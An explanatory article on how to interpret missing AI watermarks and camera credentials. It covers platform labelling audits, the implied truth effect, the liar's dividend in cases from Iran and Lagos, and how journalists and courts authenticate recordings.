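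Better marking of honest content makes this mistake worse. If a new law led every harmless image to carry a mark, the average would rise to 90.5%. An editor who applied that average to a disputed picture would put the chance of AI generation at about 1%, when the correct figure for deceptive images would still be 9.6%.

The average detection rate can be a starting point for estimating how much of a platform's content is AI-generated. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes using watermarks to answer questions about the whole media environment instead of settling the origin of a single item. The average should not be used to judge a single disputed video, such as one that a government and its opponents are fighting over.

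Suppose again that the newsroom's video has neither kind of mark. If 5% of real recordings have a capture credential and 5% of deceptive fakes keep an AI mark, the likelihood ratios for the two absences are about 1.05 and 0.95. If the absences are independent among real recordings and among deceptive fakes, the ratios multiply to 1, and the chance that the video is fake stays at 10%.

### Why false alarms matter less here

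The false-alarm rate hardly affects these calculations. If 70% of AI images were marked and a detector raised a false alarm on 15% of unmarked images instead of 0.1%, a negative result would lower the chance that an image is AI-generated to 3.8% instead of 3.2%. The rate matters far more for a positive result, which would raise the chance to only 34% instead of 99%.

A strict detection threshold mainly makes positive results more reliable. Kazempourradi and colleagues, for example, use a one-in-a-million false-positive rate when the verifier knows the payload. They assume that unmarked content decodes to random bits, which their measurements support but can't prove. A stricter threshold also makes negative results less informative, because the verifier misses more watermarks that compression or cropping has damaged.

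### What platforms label and what they strip

In several audits, researchers have uploaded AI-generated files to social platforms to see what happened to them. Most of the published figures count visible labels. A missing label is weaker evidence than a missing mark, because a platform can receive a file with its mark intact without showing viewers a label.

In October 2025 the Washington Post tested a video from OpenAI's Sora generator. OpenAI described the Content Credentials in its videos as an industry-standard signature, but the Post concluded that the industry was not using the standard, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The same month, Indicator published an audit of 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label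 content from their own generators.

A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the platform and the device used to upload it.

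The most detailed test, from September, is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They checked each file for marks, posted it on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube wherever the format allowed, and looked for platform labels 24 hours later. Although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

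| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Instagram had apparently improved a lot since March, though the two audits used different tools and Rijsbosch's team posted from a single account. The results also show that a missing label reveals little about the file. The image and the video from OpenAI both carried marks when they left its tools. Instagram and X labelled both files, but TikTok labelled neither and YouTube missed the video.

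The team then downloaded the posts where it could. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers can read generally survived. This matters for anyone checking a copy from social media, because six of the ten tools had attached Content Credentials that a public validator could read, but only three (Gemini, OpenAI and Runway) had added SynthID. If the ten tools were equally popular, which they aren't, and every SynthID watermark survived, about 30% of downloaded AI images would still have a readable mark. Under those assumptions, if an image had a 10% chance of being AI-generated, finding no mark would lower that chance to about 7%.

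All these audits used AI-generated files. A camera's manifest is in the same part of the file as a generator's, so a platform that discards one will usually discard the other. Most cameras also don't add a watermark that could survive. On a picture from social media, a missing capture credential therefore means even less than a missing AI mark. Stripping may become less common from January 2027, when, according to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to keep standard provenance data where technically feasible.

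### Deepfakes that people actually posted

Auditors usually leave the marks intact in test uploads, so these tests don't show what people do when they want to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with a few terms about AI itself. They examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among those from the political and crisis searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

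Posts found by searching for terms like "deepfake" or "madewithai" were labelled more often. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who mention AI in a caption are more likely to disclose it and less likely to strip the marks. We would expect this pattern if deceivers avoid marks, but the study couldn't establish the cause.

With only 43 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The measured share may also be too high for the cases that worry an editor most. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they coded as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had a platform's AI label. Nobody can count the convincing fakes that had no label and also fooled the researchers.

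### Generators without marks, and marks that attackers can remove

The easiest way to make an unmarked fake is to use a generator that doesn't add marks. In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. In September, Rijsbosch's team found metadata in a Meta image, but no Content Credential that a validator could read. The image and video from another tool, Luma, had only a visible watermark. People can also run an openly available model on their own computer and skip the marking step.

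A company that kept a log of what its users generated could search it for an unmarked picture. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* points out that such logs raise privacy concerns and don't help when somebody runs an open-source tool locally.

Someone who uses a mainstream generator has to remove its watermark, and ordinary handling is unlikely to do that. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports a detection rate above 99% for SynthID on images after common edits, and lists StegaStamp, an older research watermark, as able to survive being printed and photographed. These results cover only accidental damage, and according to the paper, no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows how the system works inside.

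Recent attacks on watermarks are effective. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal competition, which removed watermarks almost perfectly with very little loss of image quality, and similar work on speech. They also cite a study in which editing images with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many AI pictures, broke watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortion. Such a model redraws the picture, so it can lose a faint pattern that contributes nothing to the picture's appearance. Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks, while novices can already remove visible ones.

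The illustrative 5% for deceptive images is therefore a guess, but a defensible one for a capable opponent, such as a government that wants to fabricate a shooting and has the money to avoid leaving a watermark. Checking for a watermark is still worthwhile, because a careless hoaxer who posts a picture straight from a chatbot will often leave it in.

### How C2PA, Google and OpenAI describe a negative result

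C2PA advises the public that if a file lacks Content Credentials, this "does not mean that its contents are not to be trusted". It stresses that this would remain important even if the standard were widely adopted, because some creators have legitimate reasons not to use it. The advice is right to warn against dismissing people's recordings, whatever the level of adoption. But it slightly understates the value of a missing mark as evidence, because if most genuine pictures were signed, a missing signature would somewhat raise the odds that a picture was fake.

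The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* compares an image without credentials to a cereal box with no nutrition label, where the buyer doesn't know what is inside. The group says Content Credentials provide a positive signal about an image's origin and history, but no negative signal about its authenticity.

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file in systems that use the metadata to measure trustworthiness. C2PA's design guidance recommends a small icon to show that credentials are present and whether they are valid. A viewer who sees no icon can't tell whether a camera never signed the picture or a platform lost the signature.

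Google's wording for AI marks is less cautious. If Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's help page says, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Google correctly adds that another company's system could have made it, but the claim about its own AI is too strong. Google says on the same page that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations and that a very small edit may never leave a detectable one. It also asks people who upload a screenshot to crop it tightly around the picture for the best accuracy, so poor cropping may also affect the result.

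OpenAI's *Content provenance*, its guide for developers, explains that a "not_detected" result means only that the tool found no supported signals in the file. The guide adds that the file may still be AI-generated, because somebody may have stripped the metadata, OpenAI may have generated the content before it introduced these signals, or another company's model may have produced it. A newsroom that reports a negative check should name the tool and the marks it looked for. It can accurately write "We found no SynthID watermark in this copy." Writing "We found no evidence of AI" would encourage readers to conclude that the video is real.

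### When absence is evidence

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that a missing capture credential would be grounds for suspicion only if people applied provenance tools to all content, real and synthetic. The environment would also have to be fairly stable and centralised, with no adversaries, and most hosts would have to be able to preserve and interpret the metadata. Open social media meets none of these conditions. *Dream machine* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has proposed "fingerprinting real media" instead of chasing AI content. This would help people confirm real pictures that kept their marks, but a missing mark would be suspicious only if nearly all real pictures were marked and platforms, including Instagram, stopped discarding the records.

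A closed feed can meet the conditions. Suppose a news agency gives its staff cameras that sign every frame, and the photographers send the original files through a system that preserves manifests. Then a picture arrives under a staff photographer's name without a credential. If 99% of genuine pictures arrive signed, the likelihood ratio is about 100, and the picture desk has good reason to stop and check.

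The chance that an unsigned file is fake depends on how common fakes are among the files the desk receives. The figure of 92% assumed that one file in ten was fake, which would be a very high rate for an agency's own staff. If only one in 1,000 is fake, a missing mark raises the chance to about 9%, and a fault in the camera or the software is still the more likely explanation. A single fault can also affect many files. If an update stops a camera model from signing, every picture from that model will arrive unsigned, and ten of them are no stronger evidence of fakery than one. The sensible response is to ring the photographer and ask for the file on the memory card. Even a confirmed break in the routine would show only that the picture had not come from that camera by the usual route, and the event in it could still be real.

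A missing AI mark can also be strong evidence, but only against a narrow claim. Suppose the government alleges that Google's image generator made a witness's photograph, and an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. If the watermark survives common edits 99% of the time, a negative result on a good copy lowers that chance to about 1%. This holds only if Google was already marking such images when the picture appeared, the detector was working properly and nobody had tried to remove the watermark. The government could then claim only that some AI system made the photograph, and the negative result would be very weak evidence against that.

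## How people interpret marks and missing marks

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". Viewers, however, sometimes draw conclusions from a missing mark. Someone who scrolls past ten posts labelled "AI-generated" and then sees a newsroom's unlabelled phone video may assume it is real because it has no label. Someone who has just seen ten photographs labelled "captured with a camera" may assume the same video is fake.

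Psychologists call the first reaction the implied truth effect: labelling some items as suspect makes the unlabelled ones seem more credible. In the opposite reaction, certifying some items makes the rest seem suspect. It has no settled name, but "implied suspicion" describes it. Let $b_0$ be the average belief in an unmarked item when nothing in the feed has a mark, $b_L$ the belief in the same item when other items have warnings or AI labels, and $b_C$ the belief when other items have credentials. The two effects are then

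$$b_L > b_0 \quad\text{(implied truth)}, \qquad b_C < b_0 \quad\text{(implied suspicion)}.$$

Both comparisons need a control group that sees no marks. Suppose 60% of viewers believe the signed pictures in a feed and 45% believe the unsigned ones. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the signatures raised belief in the signed pictures from 45% or lowered belief in the unsigned ones from 60%.

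### AI labels and the posts without them

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the implied truth effect. In April 2025, the researchers showed the same 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. For example, a false claim about an unknown species at Chernobyl appeared beside a real photograph. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. For a third group, the researchers deliberately mislabelled one in three pictures.

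The results mostly fit the explanation that people treat a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true, without thinking any harder about the claim itself. Two other explanations fit less well. Labels might remind people to ask whether any post is true, which would improve their judgment of all 24 posts, or they might do this only for the labelled posts.

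| Claim and picture | Change in belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | Down about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | Down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made picture | Up about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made picture | No detectable change |

The sizes are approximate because most have to be calculated from the coefficients of the published statistical model. The paper directly reports that participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

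The team also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones, using

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of true claims that a participant believed, $F$ is the share of false claims that the participant believed, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. The control group averaged 0.47, which, given how sceptical participants were overall, corresponds to believing roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones. The groups with labels averaged 0.41. That is a tiny difference and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but it means that the labels certainly did not make people better judges of what was true.

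The third row of the table matters most for news. Putting a false caption on a real photograph is a common and easy deception, and no AI label applies to it. If the effects carried over to a platform where 300 people see such a photograph and 100 see an AI-generated fake, labels would stop about three people from believing the fake and lead about nine more to believe the false caption.

People also kept relying on the labels when many were wrong. Participants who saw mislabelled pictures were worse at rejecting false claims with AI pictures than those who saw only correct labels. A forger who strips the AI mark from a fake therefore avoids the warning and may also benefit from the labels on other people's posts.

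These effects are small, and the setting was artificial. The researchers explained the labels to participants and told them to look for false claims. The posts showed no author, and participants couldn't like or share them. Fact-checking sites didn't have enough true claims with AI pictures, so the researchers wrote true captions for pictures that had circulated with false ones.

### From warning labels to provenance displays

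The name "implied truth effect" comes from Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand, who published two experiments on fact-checkers' warnings in 2020. In the first, with 5,271 online workers, warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines but made headlines without warnings seem more accurate than they did to a control group. A missing warning can mean that fact-checkers approved the headline or that they never looked at it, and some readers assume approval.

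The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group, which saw no labels, chose 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines had a warning, people chose 36.2% of the false headlines without one. That figure dropped to 26.9% when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that an unmarked headline hadn't passed a check.

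That drop is the closest these experiments come to showing implied suspicion, but it is small, and every group that saw verified headlines also saw warnings. A fact-checker's stamp certifies that a claim is true, whereas a camera's signature certifies only where a file came from, so the result would apply to capture credentials only if viewers confuse the two.

In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues published an experiment in which 595 people in the United States and Britain rated pictures shared on social media, with and without provenance information. The information often lowered trust in deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images into one. But when the researchers showed a record as incomplete or invalid, participants sometimes disbelieved honest pictures because they took a problem with the record to be a problem with the picture.

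Honest files often have such problems, for example when a certificate has expired or an editing program doesn't support the standard. If a photographer crops a signed picture of the square in such a program, a display that reports a broken record could reduce trust in the picture more than no display would. But the label "incomplete" is close to a warning, and viewers of the phone video see no label at all. Feng's experiment is therefore good evidence that faulty marks reduce trust in honest media, but much weaker evidence about media that never had a mark.

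### When distrust spreads

Labels on particular posts can make unlabelled posts seem more credible, but a general warning about fakes seems to make people trust authentic content less. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of videos they saw. Viewers couldn't reliably tell fake videos from authentic ones, so they distrusted both. Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation and found that all three reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

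People's trust in an item can also depend on what they believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. If missing signatures work the same way, viewers won't distrust a picture for being unsigned in a feed where nothing is signed, but they may once signed pictures appear beside it. This is a hypothesis, because it extends a result about text and AI labels to pictures and signatures.

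According to the same paper, the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Similarly, people may distrust files without credentials even after reading C2PA's advice that such files may be trustworthy. However, an explanation that fails to prevent misplaced trust might still prevent misplaced doubt.

A label's wording also changes its effect. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how a picture was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. Li and Lu found that readers reacted better to a news organisation's generated picture when the organisation said it was protecting somebody's privacy than when it said it was saving money. Generated pictures still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs.

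The evidence on whether a label makes people distrust other content is more reassuring. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most such studies. Half saw a news article with a label attributing it to AI, and half saw the same article without one. The label made the article seem less accurate, but it didn't make people more worried about online misinformation in general. However, each participant read only one article, so the experiment couldn't show how the label would have affected their view of an unlabelled article beside it.

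### What people want, what they say and what they do

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of those who had seen AI labels wanted them on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little. Many also doubted the labels' accuracy. Among participants who had seen only correct labels, 67.3% reported noticing AI pictures without a label, and 48.9% had the impression that some human-made pictures had been labelled by mistake, though the question may have prompted some of those answers. Their judgments of the posts still followed the labels, so asking people only whether they trust labels would give a misleading picture of how they use them.

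Before the survey, the team held five online discussions with 18 people. Many preferred signed metadata to the other ways of labelling, although some were surprised by how easily it can be removed. Half were more worried about unlabelled AI pictures than about real photographs labelled as AI, because an unlabelled fake could misinform people and cause confusion or fear. A few thought a wrongly labelled photograph would be easier to recognise as real, for example from other pictures of the same event. The paper's title comes from one participant's reaction to the idea that labels on historic photographs could make people doubt past events.

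Wittenberg found that labels about AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with them. Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs and found that the design affected how much people trusted the label, but not how much they said they would engage with the post. Both studies measured stated intentions, which can differ from what people do.

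Evidence from real platforms is scarcer. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman studied warning labels on Twitter and found that overall they didn't change how people interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. Those labels were about misinformation, not provenance. Sharing a post also doesn't show that someone believes it, since people share posts to mock them too.

Replies reveal more, but they are hard to interpret. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) sorts replies to footage from Sudan by whether the writer trusts it. Its "distrusting" category includes doubt about either the footage or the story told about it, because commenters often expressed both. The distinction matters for provenance because a signature could help settle doubt about the footage but not about the story.

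### The liar's dividend

The government in the newsroom's case can tell viewers that the video is fake without waiting for them to become suspicious. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about convincing deepfakes.

In court, a person can benefit procedurally from the liar's dividend even if the judges eventually reject the claim that the evidence is fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* gives the example of a commander who says that somebody cloned the voice in a recording of an unlawful order.

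Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether falsely calling a real scandal misinformation works on the public. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active, two from each main party. Some participants read about an insensitive or embarrassing statement, while others watched the politician make it. Most of the experiments then compared what happened when the politician stayed silent with what happened when the politician falsely claimed the story was misinformation. In making that claim, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

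Against written reports, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of readers who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

The tactic mostly failed against video. Each form was tested twice, and only one of the four tests found a benefit, when the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections (0.14 standard deviations). This is encouraging for anyone with a recording of a real event, but it is the result most likely to be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% by November 2022, and since then anyone with a phone has been able to generate realistic video. The comparison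 with text is also slightly uneven, because the politician denied the written story but had to allege that somebody had fabricated the video.

Claims of misinformation increased support for the politician without consistently reducing belief in the scandal. Some people apparently rewarded the politician for fighting back, or for sharing their dislike of the media, while still accepting that the event had happened. A valid signature could persuade someone who doubts the recording, but it gives loyal supporters who already believe it no reason to change sides. Claims of misinformation raised support at least as much as a plain denial did, but not clearly more, so some of the gain may come simply from denying the story. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain, which suggests that outside confirmation can help.

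None of the five experiments involved marks, so they don't show whether "no camera signed this video" would be a more persuasive excuse than "this video is a deepfake".

### Iran, January 2026

Events in Iran show how the tactic works when footage is scarce and the stakes are much higher. Strikes that began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar on December 27, 2025 grew into protests across more than 30 provinces, and on January 8 the authorities shut down the internet almost completely, according to *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (Almasi, 2026). Security forces killed thousands of people. Recording the killings was dangerous because guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained anyone who had protest footage, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). One set of photographs from Shiraz showed only blood on a pavement, because raising the phone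 higher could have exposed the person holding it.

Synthetic footage filled the gap. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that by January 14 the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated videos of the protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them.

France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) reports that the Iranian government's supporters used a widely shared AI-generated image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue to cast doubt on a genuine photograph from the same morgue. France 24 confirmed the scene in the photograph with authentic videos, some filmed in the same courtyard. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) also verified three videos of bodies at the site, the Kahrizak forensic centre. But most people who heard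 that "the morgue picture" was fake had no easy way to know which picture was meant.

The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* says the accusations of AI manipulation had "the effect of calling even what's true into doubt". The accusations continued long after the protests. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, claiming it showed the January killings. Fact-checkers exposed it, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that it still helped the government, which could cite another fake as a reason to distrust all the evidence.

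AI marks could make this problem worse. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes people using AI to enhance photographs of real protesters until the images look fake. If the AI tool adds a watermark, a detector will correctly report that AI was used, and someone who wants to deny that the protester exists can cite that result.

Iran's government was also a target of the tactic. After a strike on a school in Minab on February 28, its foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of children's graves. Some opposition accounts abroad, run by people with good reason to distrust the government, extended that distrust to the photograph and called it AI-generated. Later checks found it authentic.

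Original files don't always settle such a dispute. In March a user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" as proof that AI had generated a news photographer's pictures of a bombed square in Tehran. Experts consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) thought the heatmaps were fabricated. The photographer, Erfan Kouchari, published the original and edited versions side by side, but wrote that even the raw photographs would not convince these critics. The post received 615 likes before Kouchari deleted it. Another account's bogus analysis of a New York Times photograph attracted more than 600,000 views. anlen and Alimardani still think photo agencies should require Content Credentials, and a signed original would at least have given undecided readers something to check.

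In these cases, people repeatedly and publicly used suspicion of AI to try to discredit real evidence, but the cases don't show how many viewers changed their minds. Views and likes measure attention, and many of those who called the pictures fake may have rejected them anyway. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation needs only to create an "interval of doubt" before the correction arrives. That is plausible when governments and voters have to react within days, but nobody has measured how long the doubt lasted in Iran or how far it spread.

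### Whether wider signing will make people doubt unsigned media

In January 2026 Young and colleagues predicted that secure provenance won't be possible in every case. They asked companies to study how to display provenance and to improve media literacy, so that people don't dismiss authentic media that lacks it. As more pictures carry credentials, viewers may start to treat the rest as suspect. If so, the person who filmed the soldiers on a phone would become less credible as other people's cameras began adding credentials.

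None of the experiments described here tests that prediction. Pennycook's verified headlines had fact-checkers' stamps, Feng's flawed records were visible on the pictures, and Jakesch's profiles were text. All three studies make implied suspicion plausible, but the direct evidence for the implied truth effect is much stronger. Most people are now far more likely to see AI labels than capture credentials, so labels are probably giving unlabelled posts a little undeserved credibility.

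Researchers could test this directly by showing several groups the same unsigned pictures, some honest and some deceptive, and varying only the share of surrounding pictures that carry a capture credential, from none to nearly all. The prediction is that average belief in the unsigned pictures would fall as that share grows. Some loss of belief would be reasonable in a feed where almost every honest picture is signed, so the researchers would need to compare the drop with the real risk that an unsigned picture is fake. They could also show half of each group a statement in which an official dismisses one of the honest pictures because it has no camera signature. If the statement reduced belief in that picture more in feeds with more credentials, wider signing would be increasing the liar's dividend.

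## Establishing that an event happened

When an unsigned video appears to show soldiers firing into a crowd, a newsroom has to decide whether the shooting happened. Even a perfect signature would not settle this, because a camera also signs footage of a staged scene. The newsroom would still need evidence from outside the file, and that evidence can often establish that the event happened without any signature.

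### From a file to an event

Journalists and human rights investigators have a routine for this work, and the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations (2022) turned much of it into professional standards. Investigators start by looking for the earliest copy, because reposts lose detail and pick up new captions. A reverse image search looks online for pictures that match frames from the video. If the same clip appeared three years ago in another country, the caption is false. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because search engines don't cover private chats. A journalist who can reach the uploader asks for the original file, which may include metadata that a platform deleted and opening seconds cut from the posted version.

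Journalists check where a picture was taken by comparing its rooflines, signs and lamp-post spacing with satellite images and older photographs. This method works well against false captions but less well against fabricated pictures, because an AI model can copy a well-known square from photographs.

Shadows help to fix the time. If an upright object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $L$ on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon is

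$$\alpha=\arctan\frac{h}{L}.$$

If a 6-metre lamp-post casts an 8-metre shadow, the sun is about 37° above the horizon. On a given date the sun reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. The sun follows almost the same path on another date in the year, so a journalist also checks weather records, roadworks and shop signs to tell the two dates apart.

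Other people's recordings of the same event allow a stricter test. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one phone records a gunshot 0.2 seconds after the muzzle flash and another records it after 0.5 seconds, the first phone was about 70 metres from the gun and the second about 170. Those distances should match where the two people appear to have stood, and somebody who fabricates two views of one shooting has to get them right as well. The test is rough, because an error of one frame at 30 frames a second shifts the distance by about 11 metres and some phones record sound slightly out of sync with the picture.

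A journalist can ask the person who filmed a clip what happened before and after it and who else was there, then compare the answers with unpublished parts of the original file. Someone who only downloaded the clip will struggle to answer, but a member of a film crew that staged the scene could do so easily.

None of this rules out an event staged with actors. Physical consequences are better evidence against staging because they outlast the performance. Bullets leave holes in walls, hospitals admit the wounded, and families bury the dead. A hoaxer can plant some of these traces, but each one takes more work and involves more people who might talk.

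Finally, the journalist asks who had the means and the motive to stage the scene. Means are more informative, because few groups can obtain dozens of uniforms and rifles and take over a city square without passers-by noticing. Motive is weak evidence, because protesters have as much reason to publicise a real massacre as to invent one.

### The Lekki toll gate

On October 20, 2020, Nigerian security forces opened fire on unarmed protesters at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos. The protesters belonged to #EndSARS, a movement that wanted the government to disband a police unit notorious for torture, extortion and killings. Catherine Obianuju, a DJ known as DJ Switch, broadcast the shooting live on Instagram. Her stream had no Content Credential because C2PA didn't form until the following year. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, describe the dispute that followed. The army said it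 had not been at the scene and had never fired at the protesters, and the information minister called Obianuju a purveyor of fake news.

The live broadcast made the first steps easier. Viewers watched it that evening, so what they saw could not have been edited afterward. A person can feed an old recording into a live stream, but other people at the toll gate were filming too. The activist Feyikemi Abudu warned that night that "they will change the story in the morning" and urged people to gather and save all the footage.

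On November 18, CNN published an investigation that corroborated the protesters' videos and found that soldiers had fired live ammunition into the crowd. Its reporters also identified bullet casings from the scene and linked them to weapons that the Nigerian military commonly used. The casings strongly supported the videos but could not by themselves rule out staging, because somebody could have scattered them, as somebody apparently scattered the cannonballs in Fenton's valley.

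The army withdrew both denials and admitted that its soldiers had been there and had fired, which ruled out the possibility that the soldiers in the videos were actors. The admission is especially credible because the army had more reason than anyone to call the shooting a hoax. Hamilton and Okeowo attribute the army's reversal to the amount of video evidence, so the unsigned recordings helped bring about the admission that confirmed them.

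The admission left the deaths in dispute. The army insisted that its rounds were harmless. Hamilton and Okeowo report that it claimed to have fired rubber bullets, but the title of the broadcast they cite refers to blanks. The government said nobody had died. A year later, a Nigerian judicial panel condemned the shooting as "a massacre", while the information minister was still calling it a "phantom massacre". An investigator needs evidence of wounds, hospital and mortuary records, and relatives' testimony to settle the dispute. A signature on Obianuju's stream would not have helped establish whether anyone died.

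### Why independence matters more than numbers

An army's admission and a protester's video come from different sources with opposing interests, so a single hoax is unlikely to explain both. But ten clips from one film crew share a source, and ten reposts of one clip count as only one piece of evidence. Jia and colleagues list independence among their four principles for judging evidence about media, and warn that signals that seem separate can fail together.

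A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a real shooting always produces $n$ recordings that agree. If the shooting was staged, there is a chance $c$ that one organiser controlled every source, in which case they all agree too. Otherwise, each source backs the false story with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Agreement among the sources then multiplies the odds that the shooting was unstaged by

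$$\frac{1}{c+(1-c)q^{n}} .$$

However many sources the journalist collects, they can't multiply the odds by more than $1/c$. With the invented values $c=5\%$ and $q=20\%$, three sources multiply the odds by about 17 and ten by 20, and more would add almost nothing. If the journalist instead checks the first three carefully enough to reduce $c$ to 0.5%, those three multiply the odds by 77.

A journalist who already has three recordings should therefore spend the next hour investigating the people behind them instead of looking for a fourth. The journalist should check whether they knew one another, whether their online accounts were active before the protest, and whether any of them described the shooting to a relative before the first clip appeared online. Shared politics don't prove coordination, since most people at a protest support it, but a shopkeeper who disliked the protesters and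 saw the same thing would be a valuable witness.

### How courts authenticate recordings

A court first decides whether the jury may consider a recording. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only that the party offering the recording present enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party says it is. The parties can still argue at trial about whether it is genuine and what it proves.

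Lawyers usually authenticate a video in one of two ways. A witness who saw the event can testify that the video shows it accurately, even if someone else filmed it. If nobody saw the event, as with a security camera recording at night, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party describe the recording process and show that it produces accurate results.

A capture credential fits the second method. An expert could explain how the phone signs its recordings and what the validator checked, which would help show that the process was reliable. But the same testimony would equally support a recording of actors. A witness from the square is more useful than the signature for determining whether the event was staged, because the witness can also say whether the soldiers arrived in army trucks and whether people were bleeding afterwards.

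UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* treats Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) as the likely basis for admitting computer-generated evidence, but distinguishes that evidence from deepfakes. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines Professor Imwinkelried's call to abolish the rule. Abolition would affect much more than AI, because ordinary security footage often depends on the rule.

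### US proposals on AI evidence

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but has not approved it. The committee's chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that it saw no need to amend Rule 901 yet, because courts had faced so few disputes over deepfakes, but wanted a draft ready in case that changed.

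Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item cannot rely on the claim alone and must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it true. If the party does so, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Courts already have some protection against the liar's dividend. The committee's draft note cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges have no similar power over a government spokesperson who makes the same kind of baseless claim on social media.

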